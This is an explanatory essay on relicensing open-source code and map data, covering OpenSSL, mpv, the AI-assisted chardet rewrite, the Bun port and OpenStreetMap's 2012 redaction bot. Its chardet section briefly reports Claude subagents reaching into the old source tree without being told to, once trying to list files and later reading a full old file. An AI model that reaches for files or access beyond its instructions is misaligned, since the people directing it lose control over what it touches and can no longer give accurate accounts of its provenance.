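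Kurt Roeckx replied for OpenSSL that its legal advice was to do its best to contact people. Those it reached could say no. The project would give them time and try again before assuming they had no problem with the change, and would deal with any later objections as they arose.

Bottomley (2017) defended the plan with another estoppel argument, based on a contributor's silence rather than a promise. If OpenSSL announced the change widely and allowed a reasonable time for objections, a late objector would need to show irreparable harm and a good reason for not objecting sooner. Bottomley compared this to the notice periods common in US lawsuits. Another participant had read that a project needed explicit permission from 95% of contributors and no objections. Bottomley answered that the figure had no legal basis, though more replies would make it easier to show that the notice had been adequate.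 If someone objected within the period, OpenSSL would have to rewrite the code or persuade the objector.

Moerbeek has the better argument about permission. Bottomley mainly explains why a late objector might struggle to win in court, which doesn't show that the person agreed. In the lawsuits Bottomley mentions, a court oversees the notice, whereas here the party that wanted the change wrote the notice and set the terms. Bottomley's argument is also weakest for contributors who can't be reached, which is where a project most needs it. A quarter of Kempf's first emails bounced, and someone whose email bounced may never have heard of the plan.

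The practical risk was nevertheless small. Fewer than 2% of those who replied to OpenSSL had refused. If the couple of dozen missing people felt the same way, probably none of them would object. They might not be typical, but their contributions were short and easy to replace. A reader at LWN who had worked on an archive of Alan Turing's papers said that archives similarly record their attempts to find an owner and eventually use the material anyway. Another reader pointed out that an archive can take down one item if an owner appears, while a complex program may depend on the routine it has to remove.

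Companies that build OpenSSL into their products would share that risk without having taken part in the decision. In the end, the project relied on silence less than its email had suggested. Salz confirmed in *The problem of (implicit) relinking and changed behaviour* (2018) that OpenSSL's management committee had decided to revert old changes for which it had no contributor agreement, because it wanted to change the licence with the next release. OpenSSL had hoped to publish that release in May 2018, and it had completed the move to the Apache licence by December.

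### Where MPlayer got stuck

MPlayer's developers never managed to relicense their program. mpv started as a fork of MPlayer, and its maintainer, who uses the name wm4, had turned it into a library that other programs could build on. Under the GPL, those programs would have to use the GPL too, so in December 2015 wm4 (2015) asked MPlayer's authors to allow a move to the LGPL, either for all of MPlayer or for the parts that mpv still used.

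Togni gave permission but did not think anyone could relicense all of MPlayer with reasonable effort, because it had 15 years of history and contained files from other projects. Carl Eugen Hoyos, another developer, advised against trying. In an exchange that wm4 (2016) quotes, Hoyos recalled an attempt to relicense a single file in FFmpeg, a related set of audio and video tools. The people involved first forgot the file's original authors, then could not find a working email address for them. At least one of MPlayer's original copyright holders also strongly opposed the change.

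wm4 answered that developers had successfully relicensed several pieces of MPlayer before, and that mpv no longer needed most of the rest. Some of the consent came with strings attached. Niedermayer (2016) agreed to the LGPL only once the core of MPlayer or of a major fork had actually moved to it. If several important authors had set that condition, each could have ended up waiting for the others. With only one, wm4 could label the affected files "almost LGPL" and come back to them later.

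When contributors refused or did not answer, wm4 decided what to do with each of their commits separately and explained the decision in the project's history. wm4's notes in *Commit Graph* (2017) show how fine these judgements could be. One unreachable author had only renamed a function, which wm4 considered too little for copyright. mpv used only the idea from another patch, which was to pause at the end of a file. Hoyos, who refused, might still have had a claim to some code that calculated a video's proportions, so wm4 made a different method the default and restricted the old one to GPL versions. wm4 even removed a keyboard shortcut because its anonymous author could not be found.

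By September 2017 mpv had an LGPL version. In *mpv (MPlayer fork) LGPL relicensing mostly done* (wm4, 2017), the maintainer estimated that relicensing MPlayer would take at least three times the effort, because mpv had already replaced or removed so much of the old code. MPlayer stayed under the GPL. mpv succeeded because it needed permission for less code and could switch off the parts it could not get permission for.

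mpv's *Copyright* file says that, without those parts, the LGPL version lacks "quite central" features, including video output through X11, a long-established display system on Linux. It lists several files as "probably impossible" to relicense and advises against building the ordinary player under the LGPL, though the library works. Anyone who changes the remaining GPL code must now agree that mpv may later move those changes to the LGPL without asking again.

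## Rewriting the part that cannot be relicensed

mpv could restore the features missing from its LGPL version by writing new code for them, just as the footpath group could describe a path again in new words. Copyright in software covers only the implementation, as the Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains, so someone who contributed a volume control owns that code but not the idea of a volume control.

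The new code must not copy the old, and a developer who has worked with a program for years may reproduce parts of it without meaning to. In a US lawsuit, the original author would have to show that the developer had access to the old code and that the new code is substantially similar to it. Under a test from a 1992 case, Computer Associates v. Altai, courts first set aside whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas, standard idioms and anything the problem dictates, and then compare what remains.

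### How a clean room works

In a clean-room rewrite, one team reads the old program and writes a specification of what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the specification. Anvin (2026), in the Linux kernel mailing list thread *Re: LLM based rewrites*, adds that someone must certify that the second team does not know the original code, and that all communication between the teams must be open to audit.

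For the volume control, the specification might say that the function takes a number from 0 to 100, that 0 is silent and that each step should sound equally large. It would leave out the old function's variable names and the order of its calculations, so that the second team could not copy those choices from the original author.

The best-known example is Compaq's 1982 copy of the BIOS, the start-up software built into IBM's personal computer. Such projects used to take several teams weeks or months, according to *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026).

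The law does not require a clean room, and OpenSSL worked without one, pointing volunteers to the code they were replacing. The purpose of a clean room is to provide evidence that the new code was not copied. Another message in the kernel thread argues that developers who have seen the original have to prove that none of it got into their similar program, which is "phenomenally difficult".

### The chardet rewrite

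In March 2026 a rewrite of chardet without a clean room led to a public dispute. chardet is a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, the scheme that turns its bytes into letters. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by translating Mozilla's C++ detector into Python, and released it under the LGPL. He left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained the library since 2012. It now has more than 130 million downloads a month.

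An attempt to add chardet to Python's standard library, the modules that come with the language, failed in 2015 because chardet was under the LGPL. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) quotes a 2021 comment in which Blanchard wished for a new licence but saw no way to get one. Asking for permission would have meant finding Pilgrim and probably several others, since Debian also lists Netscape, the Mozilla Foundation and the developer Ian Cordasco as copyright holders.

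The old design had become a problem too. Version 6.0.0, released on 22 February 2026, added 38 languages but processed 11 files a second, down from 55. Three days later, Blanchard began a complete rewrite with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Blanchard says the work took five days and would have taken months at best by hand. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), the result was 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0 and slightly more accurate.

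Blanchard released the new version on 2 March as chardet 7.0.0, with the same name and public interface but under the short, permissive MIT licence. Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and opened an issue titled "No right to relicense this project" on the project's GitHub page. Pilgrim argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, that the claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original, and that using a code generator gave them no extra rights.

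Blanchard agreed that there had been no strict separation between people who knew the old code and people writing the new. But Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a way to ensure that the new code does not derive from the old, and that measurements of the finished code could also show this.

Later that month Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, gave an opinion that Willison quotes. Fontana saw no basis for concluding that version 7.0.0 had to be under the LGPL, because as far as Fontana knew, nobody had identified any protected material surviving from earlier versions. Fontana stressed that this was not legal advice, and would not have chosen the MIT licence. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open source lawyer Meeker calls Fontana's view "probably the right legal analysis" on copyright.

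### What the similarity scores show

Blanchard's main evidence came from JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism. It reads a program as a series of tokens, basic elements such as keywords and operators, and calculates how much of one program matches another. Because it ignores layout and variable names, renaming everything in a copied file would not fool it. Blanchard published these scores, among others:

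| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The average can be misleading. It fell to 3.3% between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 because Blanchard had added so much new material, even though 6.0.0 still contained the old detection code. The reuse shows up in the maximum, which is 80%. For 7.0.0 both figures are tiny. The three matches behind them total 47 tokens and consist of routine import statements, standard code for a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that happened to resemble something unrelated.

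Two other checks gave similar results. Copydetect, which compares files by their digital fingerprints, found one 59% match, but it was a three-line file that most Python packages have in some form. Git's blame command attributed 1,207 lines of version 6.0.0 to Pilgrim and none of 7.0.0. Together these are good evidence that Claude did not copy the old code line by line.

Low similarity scores are much weaker evidence that the new code is independent. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would score low on similarity, yet most people would say it derived from the original. A model could also produce low scores by rewriting a program in another style while keeping its design.

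The difference in design is therefore more persuasive than the percentages, because a translation would have kept the old design. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score, and used the result with the highest confidence. The new one passes the text through 12 stages in order, and each stage either gives a definite answer or narrows the list of candidates.

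Some overlap remains, such as a table of interchangeable encodings. Blanchard regards this as factual information that any detector would need. That seems reasonable, but Blanchard chose the comparisons and has an interest in the outcome. Blanchard also published the transcripts of the rewrite, so sceptics can check the work.

### Whether knowing the old code matters

In the first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that the work had started in an empty repository with "no access to the old source tree". But according to Blanchard's later log, one of Claude's subagents (helper processes that handle part of a task) tried to list the old project's files on the first day, and Blanchard blocked it. Blanchard then told Claude to consult three old files, which were almost entirely Blanchard's own work.

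Two days later, subagents read all 567 lines of another old file, `universaldetector.py`, although Blanchard had not told them to. By then Claude had finished the detection engine and was only making the new version accept the old commands, so the file cannot have shaped the engine. According to Git's blame command, Blanchard was the last person to change 510 of those lines. He can license his own work freely, but he may only have tidied up some lines that Pilgrim wrote.

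Claude had also learned about chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old version from memory, it explained much of the internal design correctly, though it got a formula wrong, left out several detectors and invented names for things that had none. This rules out a true clean room, even if one copy of the model writes the specification and another writes the code. Tso (2026) raises this problem in *Re: LLM based rewrites* and notes that researchers got an earlier Claude model to reproduce 96% of a Harry Potter book.

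Neither kind of exposure makes the new code a copy. Someone who has read a novel can still write a different one. But exposure rules out the easiest defence, that the writer never saw the original, so the case depends on the finished code. The scores compare chardet 7 only with older versions of chardet. Claude may also have learned from other encoding detectors, so a full check would have to include those.

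### The name and the second licence change

Much of the anger was about keeping the chardet name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independent code should have its own identity, and that chardet's value lies in the trust its name has built up. Blanchard considered a new name but wanted users to get the faster version with their next update. Many projects would never have switched to a separate package.

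The name has no bearing on whether the code is a copy. Any legal question it raises would be about trademarks, and Meeker suggests that Blanchard may effectively control the name after so many years of maintenance. The name does matter to users, because the update brought them the rewrite whether or not they had heard of the dispute. If a court ever agreed with Pilgrim, they would have a licensing problem too. With a separate package, only people who chose it would have taken on that risk.

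On 24 March, with version 7.3.0, Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD and applied the change to all earlier 7.x releases. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes on a copy to include its copyright notice. 0BSD has no such condition, so it largely avoids the unsettled question of whether anyone owns the copyright in code written by an AI model. The change does not answer Pilgrim's objection, as Meeker also notes. If the new version contained Pilgrim's work, Blanchard could not give that work away under any licence. The changelog, which lists releases up to 13 April, shows no return to the LGPL.

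### What cheap rewriting does to a holdout

A holdout can block a licence change only while replacing their code costs more than the change is worth. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) shows how far that cost has fallen. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to port it to the Rust language in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. The port cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

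Sumner ported Bun to Rust to get rid of memory errors that Rust's compiler can catch, not to change its license. The port kept the old design on purpose, and Claude translated the original Zig code file by file. If a holdout had owned part of that code, the Rust version would probably have needed their permission, just like Corbet's Lisp translation. Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude, so it has an interest in a good result. Bun's large test suite worked with either language, so Sumner could check the new code against more than a million assertions. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed.

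Bun's price still gives a rough idea of what a project might pay to rewrite code instead of searching for its contributors. LLVM's last 2% is about 640,000 lines, which would cost around $200,000 to rewrite at the same rate. That estimate could be too high, since developers may already have removed some of those lines, or far too low, since the rest may be scattered in small pieces that each need their own specification and tests. Even at several times that sum, rewriting might be better than spending four more years looking for contributors.

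Rewriting the code is mostly a gain when its author has died or can't be reached. Meeker argues that copyright lasts too long for software, and that as the first generation of open source developers dies, their rights will pass to heirs who may have no interest in the projects. A rewrite would free a project from depending on those heirs.

People who refuse on principle lose much more. The LGPL was meant to keep improved versions of chardet under the same terms, and a rewrite avoids that requirement while still benefiting from the original project. Blanchard required the new version to work with programs written for the old one and to score well on chardet's test data. Earlier contributors had helped build the interface, the test files and the library's reputation. Pilgrim could object, but Blanchard did not need an answer before releasing the new version.

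Outsiders have a harder time using a rewrite in this way. Meeker warns that rewriting a program only to avoid its licence usually creates a fork, which somebody then has to maintain and persuade others to trust. Blanchard maintained the old version and also wrote the new one, which avoided this problem. Easy rewriting therefore gives the most power to whoever runs a project now and leaves its past contributors with less.

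Some developers are already changing their licences in response. In November 2026 Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's newer computers, announced it was moving from the MIT licence to the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes its complaint that others had taken unfinished code and either published it without credit or had a model rewrite it to hide its origin. The GPL gives Asahi a stronger claim against disguised copies, if it can prove the copying, but would not stop anyone from independently writing a program that does the same thing.

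Keeping the source code secret does not prevent that either. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes how the developer Brandon Thomas reportedly used Claude to recreate seven of Adobe's commercial programs, including Photoshop. The project calls them clean-room versions, built from public specifications and observation of how Adobe's software behaves. That claim may be easier to defend than Blanchard's, since Thomas had not spent more than a decade maintaining the originals and Adobe does not publish their code. But it is not yet clear how Thomas and Claude divided the work.

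## Deleting what cannot be relicensed

Dan Blanchard replaced all of chardet's old code before changing its licence, but OpenStreetMap could not do the same for its world map. In late 2011, almost 60,000 people whose work was on the map had still not accepted its new licence. In July 2012, the project ran a program over the whole database to delete what it could not relicense, and volunteers then redrew much of the deleted data.

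### Why the old licence suited data badly

OpenStreetMap first used a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which relies on copyright alone, and copyright does not cover facts. In Feist v. Rural, a dispute over a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that the effort of collecting facts does not earn copyright protection. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence and Legal FAQ/Why CC BY-SA is Unsuitable* applies this to street names and house numbers, and points out that the project's own rules weaken its copyright claim further. Mappers are supposed to record what is on the ground in a way others can verify, so two good mappers should describe a street almost identically, which leaves little room for originality.

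The share-alike condition also had a gap. A company could load the map into its own system, improve the data, publish only pictures of the result under the Creative Commons licence, and keep the improved data to itself. Mappers worried that Google might do this.

The licence was too strict for users who wanted to obey it. Read literally, it required a printed map to credit every contributor. Some companies' lawyers advised against using the map because nobody could tell them whether the share-alike condition applied only to the map or also to the book or news programme that included it. Tens of thousands of people owned the rights, so no single body could give an authoritative answer.

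The replacement, the Open Database License, keeps the attribution and share-alike requirements but relies on contract law and database rights as well as copyright. The OpenStreetMap Foundation explained to mappers that a publisher can put a finished map under any licence but has to share improvements to the underlying data.

OpenStreetMap needed contributors' permission to relicense their map data, even though this case for the new licence holds that the law barely protects such data. One reason is that the argument mainly concerns US law. The Foundation's FAQ contrasts this with UK law, which does protect the effort of collecting information, and OpenStreetMap publishes everywhere. Besides, a project that wants outsiders to respect its licence can hardly ignore the terms on which its own members contributed.

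### From an optional click to a lockout

OpenStreetMap's mappers began discussing a better licence in 2005. Two years later the project decided to have a new licence of the same kind written for databases, and the Open Knowledge Foundation released it in June 2009. A large part of the community would have preferred to put the map in the public domain, with no conditions. Others vehemently opposed this, and the OpenStreetMap Foundation wanted to keep everyone in one project.

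After the Foundation's members voted to go ahead, acceptance proceeded in stages, which the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Database License/Implementation Plan* dates as follows:

- 12 May 2010: new members had to accept contributor terms that allowed the new licence.
- 10 August 2010: existing members could accept the terms, but the page had no button for declining.
- 17 April 2011: existing members had to accept or decline before they could edit again.
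- 19 June 2011: the project locked out everyone who had not accepted.

The voluntary stage was meant to last five to ten weeks but took eight months, mainly because the working group in charge was still revising the terms and negotiating with organisations that had donated data. OpenStreetMap's *OSM License Upgrade* shows that the group had not committed to the switch when that stage opened. The group wanted to see first whether data loss would be a problem, and it kept open the option of a final vote.

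The holdouts' work stayed on the map for another year after the lockout because the old licence still applied. In *Affect of Remapping on Contributor Terms Acceptance (Numbers!)*, Poole (2011) counted how much of it there was in September 2011. In OpenStreetMap, a node is a single point with coordinates.

| | Declined | Never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mappers | 287 | 59,339 |
| Nodes | 32.3 million | 23.6 million |
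| Roads and paths | 764,000 | 1,668,000 |

Mappers who declined had about 112,500 nodes each on average, and those who never answered had about 400. Some who declined had imported whole datasets by script, which probably explains much of the gap. Persuading one mapper who declined could save as many nodes as tracking down 280 who never answered.

More than two thirds of the OpenStreetMap roads and paths at risk belonged to people who had never answered, rather than to people who had refused. OpenSSL told its contributors that it would treat silence as agreement. Under that rule, OpenStreetMap could have kept all of these roads and paths. It treated silence as refusal instead, which is easier to defend legally but meant losing far more data.

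Some people declined for reasons that had little to do with the new licence. In June 2012 Alan Mintz wrote to the project's US mailing list about Los Angeles, where one mapper, "blars", had contributed much of the tainted data in an area of 4,250 square miles. This mapper objected to the contributor terms, not to the Open Database License, because the terms let a later vote change the licence again without each contributor's approval. Mintz was not sure that blars was wrong, because the same majority that had approved the current change would hold this power.

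OpenStreetMap used a single button for accepting both the licence and the contract, so blars could not accept one without the other. Asking about the licence separately might have kept those streets on the map, but it would also have left parts of the map that OpenStreetMap could not relicense next time.

Others had declared their work to be in the public domain but still would not accept the terms. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Quick History Service* describes how volunteers could "adopt" such a mapper, which stopped the project's preview tools from flagging that person's edits. Adoption had no legal effect, and whoever adopted a mapper still had to sort out the permission. A reader in Adelaide asked why the deletion program had removed everything by a mapper called beldin, who had made a public-domain declaration on the project's wiki. The answer was that no one had ever accepted the terms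 through the map account of that name.

### How the bot recognised taint

Besides nodes, the map contains ways, which are lines or outlines that list nodes in order, and relations, which group objects such as the roads on a bus route. Tags describe what each object is. The database keeps every version of every object and the name of the account that saved it, so OpenStreetMap had better records of who contributed what than most of the software projects.

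The crudest test counts an object as tainted if anyone who had not agreed to the relicensing ever edited it. Deleting every such object would have discarded a lot of work by people who had agreed, so the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence and Legal FAQ/Rebuild Plan* used this test only to list objects to check. The project's program, known as the redaction bot, then went through each listed object's history and tried to keep the contributions of those who had agreed.

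The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Database License/Changes in the API* shows the result for a restaurant when Bob and Charlie have agreed to the new terms but Alice has declined.

| Version | Saved by | Contents | After the bot's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | Location, restaurant | Public |
| 2 | Alice | Location, restaurant, pizza | Hidden |
| 3 | Charlie | Location, restaurant, pizza, "Luigi's" | Hidden |
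| 4 | The bot | Location, restaurant, "Luigi's" | Public |

The bot hid version 2 because Alice saved it. Charlie only added the restaurant's name, but each version is a complete copy of the entry, so version 3 also contains Alice's pizza tag. The bot therefore hid version 3 too and saved a fourth version with the name but without the pizza tag.

The current entry is then clean, but its public history jumps from version 1 to version 4. Charlie's contribution is still on the map but is missing from that history, so a reader would conclude that the bot named the restaurant. The bot put versions like Charlie's in a separate category, *License Change Redaction B*, so that OpenStreetMap could later publish some details, such as the user and the date.

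Redaction hid the old versions but kept them in the database, marked, where moderators could still open them. For deleted nodes, the bot also set the latitude and longitude to zero, because even a record of a deletion contains coordinates, which might have come from a holdout.

What happened to a road depended heavily on who had first drawn it. The bot could undo a holdout's changes to someone else's road by removing a tag or restoring an earlier clean version of the shape. But a road that a holdout had created had no earlier clean version, so the bot had to delete it, even if others had added to it since.

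Removing one object could also force the removal of another. In the forum thread *Redaction :-(*, a user asked why the bot had deleted a path drawn by a mapper who had agreed to the relicensing. The path had two nodes, one of them created by someone who had not agreed. Removing that node left the path with only one, and a line needs at least two.

### Why a deletion leaves no taint

While the bot was still in development, mappers drafted rules for taint on the OpenStreetMap Wiki page *Open Data License/What is clean?*. Ramm (2012), in *Licence redaction ready to begin*, called the page early brainstorming, and the final program did not follow it in detail. But it contains the fullest reasoning on what to do when a holdout's contribution was to remove something.

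The draft counts anything that a holdout added, moved or changed as tainted, and anything a holdout deleted as clean. It supports this with what it calls the deletion paradox. Suppose that A adds a node, B deletes it, and neither accepts the new terms. The project would have to remove the node to undo A's work and put it back to undo B's, so if it must undo both, the database can never be clean.

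Someone could avoid the paradox by undoing the two edits in reverse order, first restoring the node and then removing it, which would leave an empty spot and nothing more to undo. The draft also makes a better argument, that a deletion leaves nothing in the database for anyone to own. Reversing a deletion could also make the map wrong, for example by restoring a shop that a holdout had removed because it had closed.

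The bot seems to have worked on the same principle. The wiki's page for programmers warns that a holdout's set of edits with a comment such as "re-aligned roundabout" may now show just a couple of deletions, because everything else is hidden.

### Roads cut in two

OpenStreetMap attaches a history to each numbered object, which caused trouble whenever a mapper had split a road, for example to give part of it a different speed limit. One piece keeps the old number and history, while the other becomes a new object whose history begins with the mapper who split the road.

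Edgars (2011), in *An example of the complications inherent in determining tainted ways*, examined Westwood Boulevard, a suburban road near Orlando, Florida. Mappers had split it into 28 ways. All 28 derived from roads edited by people who had not agreed, but only one had such a person in its own history. Of the road's 189 nodes, 55 had a tainted history, but only one was still where someone who had not agreed had placed it. Depending on the rule, the project might have needed to replace one node or the whole road.

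In *Splitting a way may completely hide a taint*, Edgars described a mapper who cuts a tainted road near one end, deletes the longer part and redraws the whole road from scratch. Whether the new road carries the old history depends on which end the mapper happened to cut, although the two cases are legally the same.

Ramm (2011) replied that the opposite error could also happen. A holdout might split a road just to add half of it to a relation, and both halves would then look like the holdout's work. After the bot had started, a reader commenting on OpenStreetMap's launch announcement gave an example. A willing mapper draws a road from Paris to Geneva, and a holdout splits it at Dijon. The Paris half keeps its history, but the Geneva half now appears to be the holdout's creation, so the bot deletes it. The reader also said that holdouts in Romania had split roads to mark bridges, and that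 the roads now had gaps where the bridges had been.

Ramm thought any policy would err one way or the other, and later told someone who wanted a summary of the algorithm for a lawyer that the outcome mattered more than the algorithm. If anyone could point to a holdout's protected work still in the database, the project would have to remove it, however sensible the rules had sounded.

### The deletion run

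OpenStreetMap had planned to change its licence on 1 April 2012. The deletion bot had to remove everything that lacked permission and nothing that had it, according to OpenStreetMap's *license change update getting it right* (2012). Developers wrote a public set of tests, each of which gave the bot an edit history and compared its output with the right answer. People who could not program could describe a case in ordinary prose. Some tests still failed in early April, and the bot started more than three months late.

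OpenStreetMap (2012) announced that the bot would begin on 11 July with Ireland and the UK. By then the project had published a last complete copy of the map under the old licence. An earlier plan would have stopped all editing during the run, but mappers could keep editing, with advice to save often when the bot was nearby.

The bot processed the world in squares of one degree of latitude and longitude, with several copies running in parallel. Sometimes an internal check failed and left a square unfinished. OpenStreetMap's *redactions progressing* (2012) attributes some failures to bugs and others to temporary glitches, and reports that developers ran the bot again on those squares. The project had expected the job to take about a month, but the main pass finished on 25 July, two weeks after the planned start.

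The worst mistake happened in Poland. Polish mappers had copied a lot of data from UMP, a sister project that used the same Creative Commons licence, so the copying had been lawful. The licence change made all of that data suspect. UMP's contributors then gave permission one by one, so the bot needed a whitelist of individual objects to keep. Fairhurst (2012) reported in *Redaction progress* that the bot had first processed Poland with a whitelist missing. The team reversed those changes and left Poland for the final pass.

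That was possible because the bot had only hidden the old versions. Speed also mattered, because mappers start filling gaps as soon as they notice them, and restoring the old roads after that creates duplicates. The team delayed running the bot on Haiti and the Dominican Republic to give volunteers more time to redraw the map first.

### What more than 99% leaves out

In February 2012 the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Contact And Remap Campaign* (2012) forecast that 1.9% of ways would be lost and that a further 0.6% might have to be reverted to an earlier state. After the bot finished, OpenStreetMap announced that it had kept more than 99% of the data and that the difference was barely noticeable in most places. Volunteers had redrawn many roads in the meantime, but the two figures do not show how much they saved, because the forecast counted ways and the result counted all data.

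A reader commenting under the announcement explains why the overall percentage is a poor measure of how useful the map still was. A winding footpath may have 200 nodes, while a straight main road needs only two. If the bot keeps the footpath and deletes the road, it has kept 200 of 202 nodes, or just over 99%, but the town has lost its main road.

The same reader thought main roads were especially at risk. Early mappers had drawn the most important roads first, and many had left the project before they heard about the new licence. Poole's figures fit this explanation. People who never answered accounted for 42% of the nodes at risk but 69% of the roads and paths.

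Counting objects also doesn't show how roads depend on each other. A route planner cannot use a motorway with a missing section, even if the other 99% is intact. A reader in Portugal found major roads that no longer connected, and others that had lost so many nodes that they ran straight through lakes and buildings.

The damage was very uneven, because one prolific holdout could have drawn most of a city. OpenStreetMap said the deletions were most concentrated in Poland and Australia. The forum post *Tsunami in Poland* reported that many Polish cities had disappeared completely. Readers described large gaps in Sydney and Adelaide, and a reader in Cairo expected a slow recovery because there were so few local mappers. In the Netherlands, the bot left many supermarkets on the map as points with no name or any sign that they were shops. The local reports come from people upset about the damage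 to their own areas, and some exaggerate, but the project's announcement confirms the general pattern.

Mappers who agreed to relicense their work also lost some of it. In a post on 19 July titled *Der OSMF Redaction Account-Bot dreht gerade durch und löscht massenweise Straßen*, Yabba (2012) complained that the bot was deleting roads that Yabba had spent years checking, largely with GPS recordings. Yabba argued that anyone who edits a road after a holdout has confirmed it. Others replied that if a holdout had created the line, Yabba should have redrawn it from scratch.

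Yabba's complaint is understandable, but the replies are right about what the bot could detect. If Yabba had driven along a road, found its shape accurate and added a speed limit, the line would still be the one the holdout drew, and the edit would not show whether Yabba had checked it. Yabba drew the obvious conclusion and decided to delete and redraw everything before editing it in future. That would protect a mapper's own work, but it would be a bad habit for a shared map.

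In *Bot destroying things (MPs)*, McNally (2012) told another angry mapper that the project had known for more than a year that such things could happen.

### The people who left

Bégin, Devillers and Roche (2017), in *Contributors’ Withdrawal from Online Collaborative Communities*, tried to estimate how many mappers the licence change drove away. Volunteers rarely announce that they are leaving, so the researchers inferred departures from the dates of edits. They used a September 2014 copy of the project's history, which contained 25 million sets of changes by 464,858 contributors.

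Someone who edits every day has probably left after a silent month, while someone who edits twice a year has not. The researchers therefore set a separate limit for each person. They used a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever pattern the gaps between edits follow. If a person has had n gaps with standard deviation s, the chance that the next gap exceeds the average by k × s or more is at most

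1 / (1 + k² × n/(n − 1)).

Setting this to 5% gives a k of about 4.4 for a mapper with a long record. A mapper who edits every 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 5 days, would count as gone after about 32 days without an edit. Mappers with fewer than three active days had too short a record for this calculation, so they got a standard limit of 598 days.

The researchers then counted departures per day, leaving out people who had contributed only once. They removed the long-term trend and the yearly cycle, and looked for peaks that did not coincide with a rush of newcomers. Finally, they compared the peaks with a list of more than 3,500 events in the project's history. Four peaks matched stages of the licence change:

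| Date | Event | Estimated departures |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2011 | Members had to accept or decline | 255 |
| 19 June 2011 | Lockout of those who had not accepted | 1,117 |
| 13 December 2011 | Debate about which data to remove | 111 |
| 1 April 2012 | Planned date of the deletions | 501 |

These add up to about 2,000 people. Bégin and colleagues add another 400 to 450 who had declined the new terms and whose contributions were no longer in the data. Their figure is higher than Poole's 287, which covers only people who still had objects on the map. Bégin and colleagues put the total at 1% of contributors, which is consistent with counting only the roughly 217,500 people who had made a first edit by the end of 2011. The total would be about 0.5% of everyone in the dataset.

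The June 2011 peak in departures was the largest in the project's history, and the lockout probably contributed to it. But the only evidence is that the dates coincide. Nobody asked these mappers why they stopped, and some might have left that summer anyway. The researchers suggest that some accepted the terms only to save their work and then left, and that others lost heart when data disappeared. The loss of data cannot explain the 2011 departures, because the deletion bot did not run until July 2012.

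The estimates are also rough. For each event, the researchers added up the days within a three-week period on which departures were above the expected level, and ignored the days below it. Random variation would therefore produce a positive number even around a date when nothing happened. But the method misses anyone who gradually lost interest over the following year because of the dispute.

None of the listed peaks falls in July 2012, when the bot was deleting roads and people were posting furious comments. If the licence change drove people away, it seems to have done so mostly when the project made them choose, a year before the deletions.

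### Redrawing the map

Volunteers had started replacing holdouts' work long before the bot ran. Between June and September 2011, before anyone had called for a major effort, the number of roads and paths at risk fell by 1.9% and the number of nodes by 3.3%. The February 2012 campaign asked mappers to redraw what they could and to contact undecided people in their area, since a message from someone local was more likely to get an answer.

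Mappers could use aerial photographs, their own knowledge and contributions from people who had agreed, but they could not copy what a holdout had drawn. The wiki's draft rules had a procedure for facts that had not changed. If a holdout had tagged a restaurant as serving pizza and it still did, a mapper was supposed to delete the tag, save the entry, and then add the tag again from their own source. The entry would look the same as before, but its history would show that the tag came from somebody who had agreed.

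The work was simpler after the bot had run, because mappers no longer had to avoid old data and could treat the gaps like any unmapped area. A group of six started redrawing and reconnecting the streets of Sydney. In Poland, volunteers asked mappers in other countries to help by tracing from aerial photographs.

Tracing restores the lines quickly, but a photograph does not show a street's name or whether it is one-way. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Remapping* page, the map still has some artefacts of this mass tracing. Ten years later, in *Happy ODbL Planet Anniversary!*, Zverik (2022) remembered Poland and Australia as "particularly broken" but thought the repair had gone better than expected. Zverik concluded that the community mattered more than the map, and that the project could survive losing the map. We cannot tell from one participant's memory how long repairs took in Cairo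 or Adelaide, or how much local detail was never replaced.

### Deleted data that came back

Some mappers tried to keep the old data instead of replacing it. They copied a holdout's roads and pasted them in as new objects, whose history showed only a willing mapper's name. One reader reported that people had moved many nodes by a small fixed distance before saving them, so that the coordinates no longer matched. The bot checked objects by their history, so it could not recognise these copies.

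People had to find tainted changes from accounts willing to relicense by hand. The preview service kept a list of these changes, which included pasted copies and an import of roads in Kosovo that was available only under a Creative Commons licence. After the bot had finished, the account pnorman carried out a separate clean-up, which pnorman describes in *Post-License Change Cleanup Redaction* as consisting largely of copy-and-paste remapping. A second pass, which ended on 1 September, removed a small remainder, mostly in Poland, Germany and Russia.

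Copying is harder to prove for maps than for software. Blanchard could cite low similarity scores as evidence that the new chardet was independent, but an honest mapper cannot, because a careful new survey of a street ought to match the old one closely. The Romanian reader complained that, because the bridge had not moved, anyone who put it back would enter nearly the same data that the bot had deleted.

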